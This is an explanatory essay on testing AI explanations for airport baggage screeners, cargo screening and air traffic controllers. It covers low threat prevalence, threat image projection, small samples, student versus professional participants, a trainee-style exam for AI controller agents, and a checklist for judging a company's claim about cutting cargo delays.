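In the miscue experiment with professional screeners, 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, compared with about one in 930 alarms in the earlier cargo example.

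This changes what a screener can infer from an explanation, even if the explanation is equally accurate. Suppose, as in the earlier cargo example, that the explanation supports 95% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. The table shows the chance that an alarm is true.

| | 48 of 80 alarms true | One in 1,000 alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation supports the alarm | 88% | 0.5% |
| Explanation doesn't support it | 9% | 0.006% |

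Participants in the experiment would soon learn that a supported alarm usually means a bomb, but at work about 210 of every 211 supported alarms would be false. Screeners could easily learn to ignore an explanation that looked very useful in the laboratory.

Rarity also affects how people search. In many laboratory searches, including Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment, half of the images contain a target. In mammography, 0.3–0.4% of the women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of images with targets from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

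One cause is that people who rarely see a threat want more evidence before they call a bag suspicious, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer threats. Sterchi and colleagues cite baggage experiments in which the two rates fell together roughly as the formula for d<sub>a</sub> predicts when s is 0.6.

Suppose that when threats are common, a screener finds 85% of them and stops 15% of harmless bags. If the false alarm rate falls to 2% when threats are rare, the formula predicts that the screener will find only about two-thirds of them. The miss rate more than doubles, although the screener's detection ability, measured by d<sub>a</sub>, is unchanged. The usual measure, d′, would rise from 2.07 to 2.48, as if the screener had improved.

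*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of such studies, reports that people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image and deciding sooner that there is nothing to find.

When real threats are rare, it's hard to predict whether an explanation will help. A heat map might draw a screener's attention to an object they would have skipped. But a screener who already expects every alarm to be false might treat a weak explanation as a reason to clear the bag. Experiments with frequent threats can't settle this, because their participants have good reason to take every alarm seriously.

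Researchers can make threats only so rare before a test becomes too long to run. If each screener is to see ten threats and spends five seconds on each image, a test with threats in 1% of images takes about an hour and 25 minutes. With one threat in 10,000 images, it would take about 139 hours.

### Projecting fake threats onto real bags

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also led to more false alarms.

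Many airports do something similar during normal work, using threat image projection (TIP). TIP inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag as usual and gets feedback on whether they caught the fake threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports also use the results to measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take more training and pass a test before they resume screening.

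In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners at a European airport caught 88% of projected threats, but they might not catch the same share of real ones. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% of the airport's projections had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, the projection software might make a threat pass through the heel of a shoe, or put a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

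A flaw or an unrealistic scenario appeared in 65% of the images of trays of loose items, compared with 8% of the images of bags. If screeners can recognise the fake images by their flaws, their hit rate will overstate how well they detect real threats. They may even start to look for flaws instead of threats.

A hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so an airport that wants to know whether explanations help should count the harmless bags that screeners stop as well.

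Even so, TIP can test screeners on known threats while they work with a real queue and a real supervisor, which no laboratory can do. An airport could show explanations to a randomly chosen half of its screeners and compare both error rates. One obstacle is that the alarm software may analyse the bag before TIP adds the fake threat to the image. Researchers would then have to add the alarm and its explanation by hand. The trial would test how screeners respond to a staged explanation, but not whether the software can produce a good one. Airports also use TIP on other consignments, so a similar trial might be possible with cargo.

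### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

The screeners in the miscue experiment had up to 15 seconds for each image, and those in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment had up to 20. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that screeners at a busy checkpoint spend an average of 3–5 seconds per image. An explanation that takes two seconds to read fits easily into 15 seconds, but it would lengthen a four-second inspection by half. Screeners under that time pressure might skip the explanation, or read it instead of looking at the rest of the bag.

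Participants in an experiment also face few consequences for their mistakes. At work, a screener who misses a gun may face an inquiry, while one who stops too many bags has to answer to passengers and a supervisor. The first pressure encourages screeners to stop more bags and the second to stop fewer, so researchers can't correct for the absence of these pressures by assuming that everyone is more careful at work.

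Studies can also differ from real operations in how much feedback people get. *AI-assisted airport luggage screening*, a summary by sachiniw, describes a 2014 experiment in which participants with no screening experience looked for knives with the help of an AI tool and found out after each bag whether they had been right. People can quickly learn from such feedback when the AI tends to fail. At an airport, screeners who clear a bag normally get such feedback only from TIP.

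Most of the experiments also test one person alone. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, controllers make the immediate decisions for their sectors, planning controllers coordinate handovers and traffic flow, and supervisors decide whether to switch a system on or off. If the risk seems high, controllers can temporarily disable particular AI functions and return to manual procedures. An explanation that a controller understands may still be useless if it doesn't help them tell a colleague why they are about to turn an aircraft. And an experiment that only lets participants accept or reject advice can't show whether they would have preferred to switch the system off.

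Fatigue can build up even in a short test. After a session of about an hour, the screeners in Chavaillaz and colleagues' study rated their fatigue at 12.6 out of 20, and the students rated theirs at 15.2. Working with the detector made no significant difference to these ratings. But one session can't reproduce the end of a night shift, when a controller may be least able to check an explanation against the radar picture and most tempted to accept it.

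Practice could make explanations more or less useful. People learn where to look on a new display, so reading it takes less time. They also learn how reliable it is, and the Spanish controllers who tested the TAPAS software rarely consulted explanations once they understood the system. Measuring only on the first day could therefore exaggerate both how long explanations take to read and how much they help.

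Small samples also limit what a study can show. Hurter and colleagues and Cartocci and colleagues analysed the same 21 ARTIMATION participants but reached different conclusions about which display they preferred. Even a unanimous result from a small group is uncertain. If all eight controllers in a random sample preferred one display, the share of all controllers who prefer it could still be as low as 63%. If all 146 controllers in a larger random sample preferred it, that lower limit would be 97%.

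Scenario studies can recruit large samples of professionals. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) recruited 152 security officers at three US airports over 11 days and kept the data from 146. The officers volunteered in addition to their regular duties and received only light refreshments, because the researchers weren't allowed to pay federal employees. Such volunteers may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

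### When students can stand in for professionals

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often test students or members of the public instead. Testing only students in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment would have exaggerated the value of the detector's frames, which clearly helped only the students. The professional screeners also followed 76% of the detector's alarms, while the students followed 58%.

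Much of the screeners' apparent compliance with the detector may have come from spotting the same weapon themselves. The detector was correct in 75% of its alarms, and screeners are better at finding guns and knives by themselves. Their agreement with it therefore doesn't establish that they trusted it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) raises a similar problem. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice could be wrong.

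Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also responded more to information about how well the adviser had been tested. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. The public switched about equally often in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason.

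At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is hardly better than guessing when there are two possible answers. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so they can sensibly change their answers more often. This doesn't explain the cadets' greater sensitivity to testing, but it means a high switching rate isn't necessarily evidence of over-reliance.

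The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public sample. They were all at one American academy, while the public sample was international. The comparison therefore can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets are also only stand-ins for serving officers.

Lay participants are most useful when the question depends on abilities that nearly everyone shares. They can show that a label is ambiguous, that a red bar distracts people from the text beside it, or that a 40-word message takes too long to read. If most of them misread a colour scale, a designer should fix it before testing it with professionals. Professionals are needed when participants must check the explanation against knowledge gained at work, such as what a detonator looks like on an X-ray or how quickly an airliner can turn.

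Cartocci and colleagues found that less experienced controllers thought the AI had a greater effect on their work than experts did. A study that uses students at a controller school should therefore report their results separately from those of working controllers.

### Putting AI agents through a controller's exam

Project Bluebird has a stricter way of deciding whether performance in a simulator is good enough. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees, which follows the UK aviation regulator's requirements. The project used the adapted course to assess Hawk and Falcon, the two agents whose displays controllers had commented on in the think-aloud sessions.

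Human trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector and then take exams on exercises they haven't seen. The agents could likewise run the practice exercises freely, but not the exam ones. In the exam, an instructor watches the agent control traffic in three 30-minute runs. The instructor grades each skill on a four-level scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent passes only if every skill is satisfactory.

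| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon never let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, but according to the assessor's comments it failed on safety because in several situations it hadn't ensured that they would stay apart. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart throughout, but the comments list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that remain safe even if they never give another. For example, a controller can tell an aircraft to stop climbing 1,000 feet below another one instead of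 relying on a prediction that it will climb past in time. A study that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

The grades are fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement about how the runs ranked was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they agreed as well about the agents as about the trainees. One instructor could still be harsher than another, which is a good reason to have an assessor review the reports.

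Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret because its developers changed it in response to the assessor's comments, and both rounds seem to have used the same three exam exercises. Some of the improvement might not carry over to new traffic. Carvell and colleagues also checked that their simulator reproduced the flight paths from the college's simulator, with average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a mile or less. This check compares two simulators, so it doesn't show how closely either matches real flights.

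The exam also covers only the basics. It leaves out communication and human factors, and the agents send their instructions through software, so no pilot can mishear them. Most importantly, the exam tests the agents but not their explanations.

Researchers could adapt it for that purpose by having controllers work through the exam exercises with an agent's advice. Half the controllers would see circles around the relevant aircraft, and half would not. Instructors who didn't know which display each controller had used would then grade the traffic handling. If the circles led controllers to accept a risky climb, the instructors could lower the safety grade even if the aircraft never came too close to each other.

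### A checklist for a claim about cargo delays

Suppose a company announces that its explanations "cut unnecessary cargo delays by 30%". Its evidence is an online test in which 60 students judged X-ray images of cartons that had set off an alarm. Half of the alarms were true. Students who saw only the alarm sent 60% of the false alarms for investigation, while those who also saw an explanation sent 42%, which is 30% lower.

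1. What did the researchers measure? They counted decisions to investigate, not hours of delay. At a terminal where the specialist comes once a week, each carton that still needs opening could wait as long as before.
2. What was the comparison? Both groups saw the same alarms, so the difference comes from the explanation and not from the detector.
3. What happened to the true alarms? Suppose the students investigated 95% of them without the explanation and 90% with it. The explanation then doubled the share of threats they released. With the costs in the earlier cargo example and one true alarm in 1,000, the average loss per alarm rises from 1.10 to 1.42. Investigating every alarm would cost only 1.
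4. How common were the threats? Half of the alarms in the test were true, compared with perhaps one in 1,000 at work, or fewer. Cargo staff who expect a false alarm might release even more of the true ones.
5. Who took part, and what could they check? Students may be unable to recognise a harmless machine part that a cargo screener sees every day. They also had no declaration to compare with the image and no colleague to ask.
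6. What did a decision cost the participants? If an investigation only meant clicking a button, the students had no reason to avoid it. A screener who knows that a pallet will miss its flight does.
7. How does anyone know that a delay was unnecessary? In the test, the researchers knew what was in every carton. At a terminal, nobody knows what was in a carton that staff released without opening it. The company would have to plant test items or search a random sample of the released cartons.
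8. Did the effect last? The students took part once. Staff who have seen 500 false alarms may treat the explanation quite differently.

The company could honestly say that in an online test with students, explanations reduced the share of false alarms sent for investigation from 60% to 42% and raised the share of real threats released from 5% to 10%.
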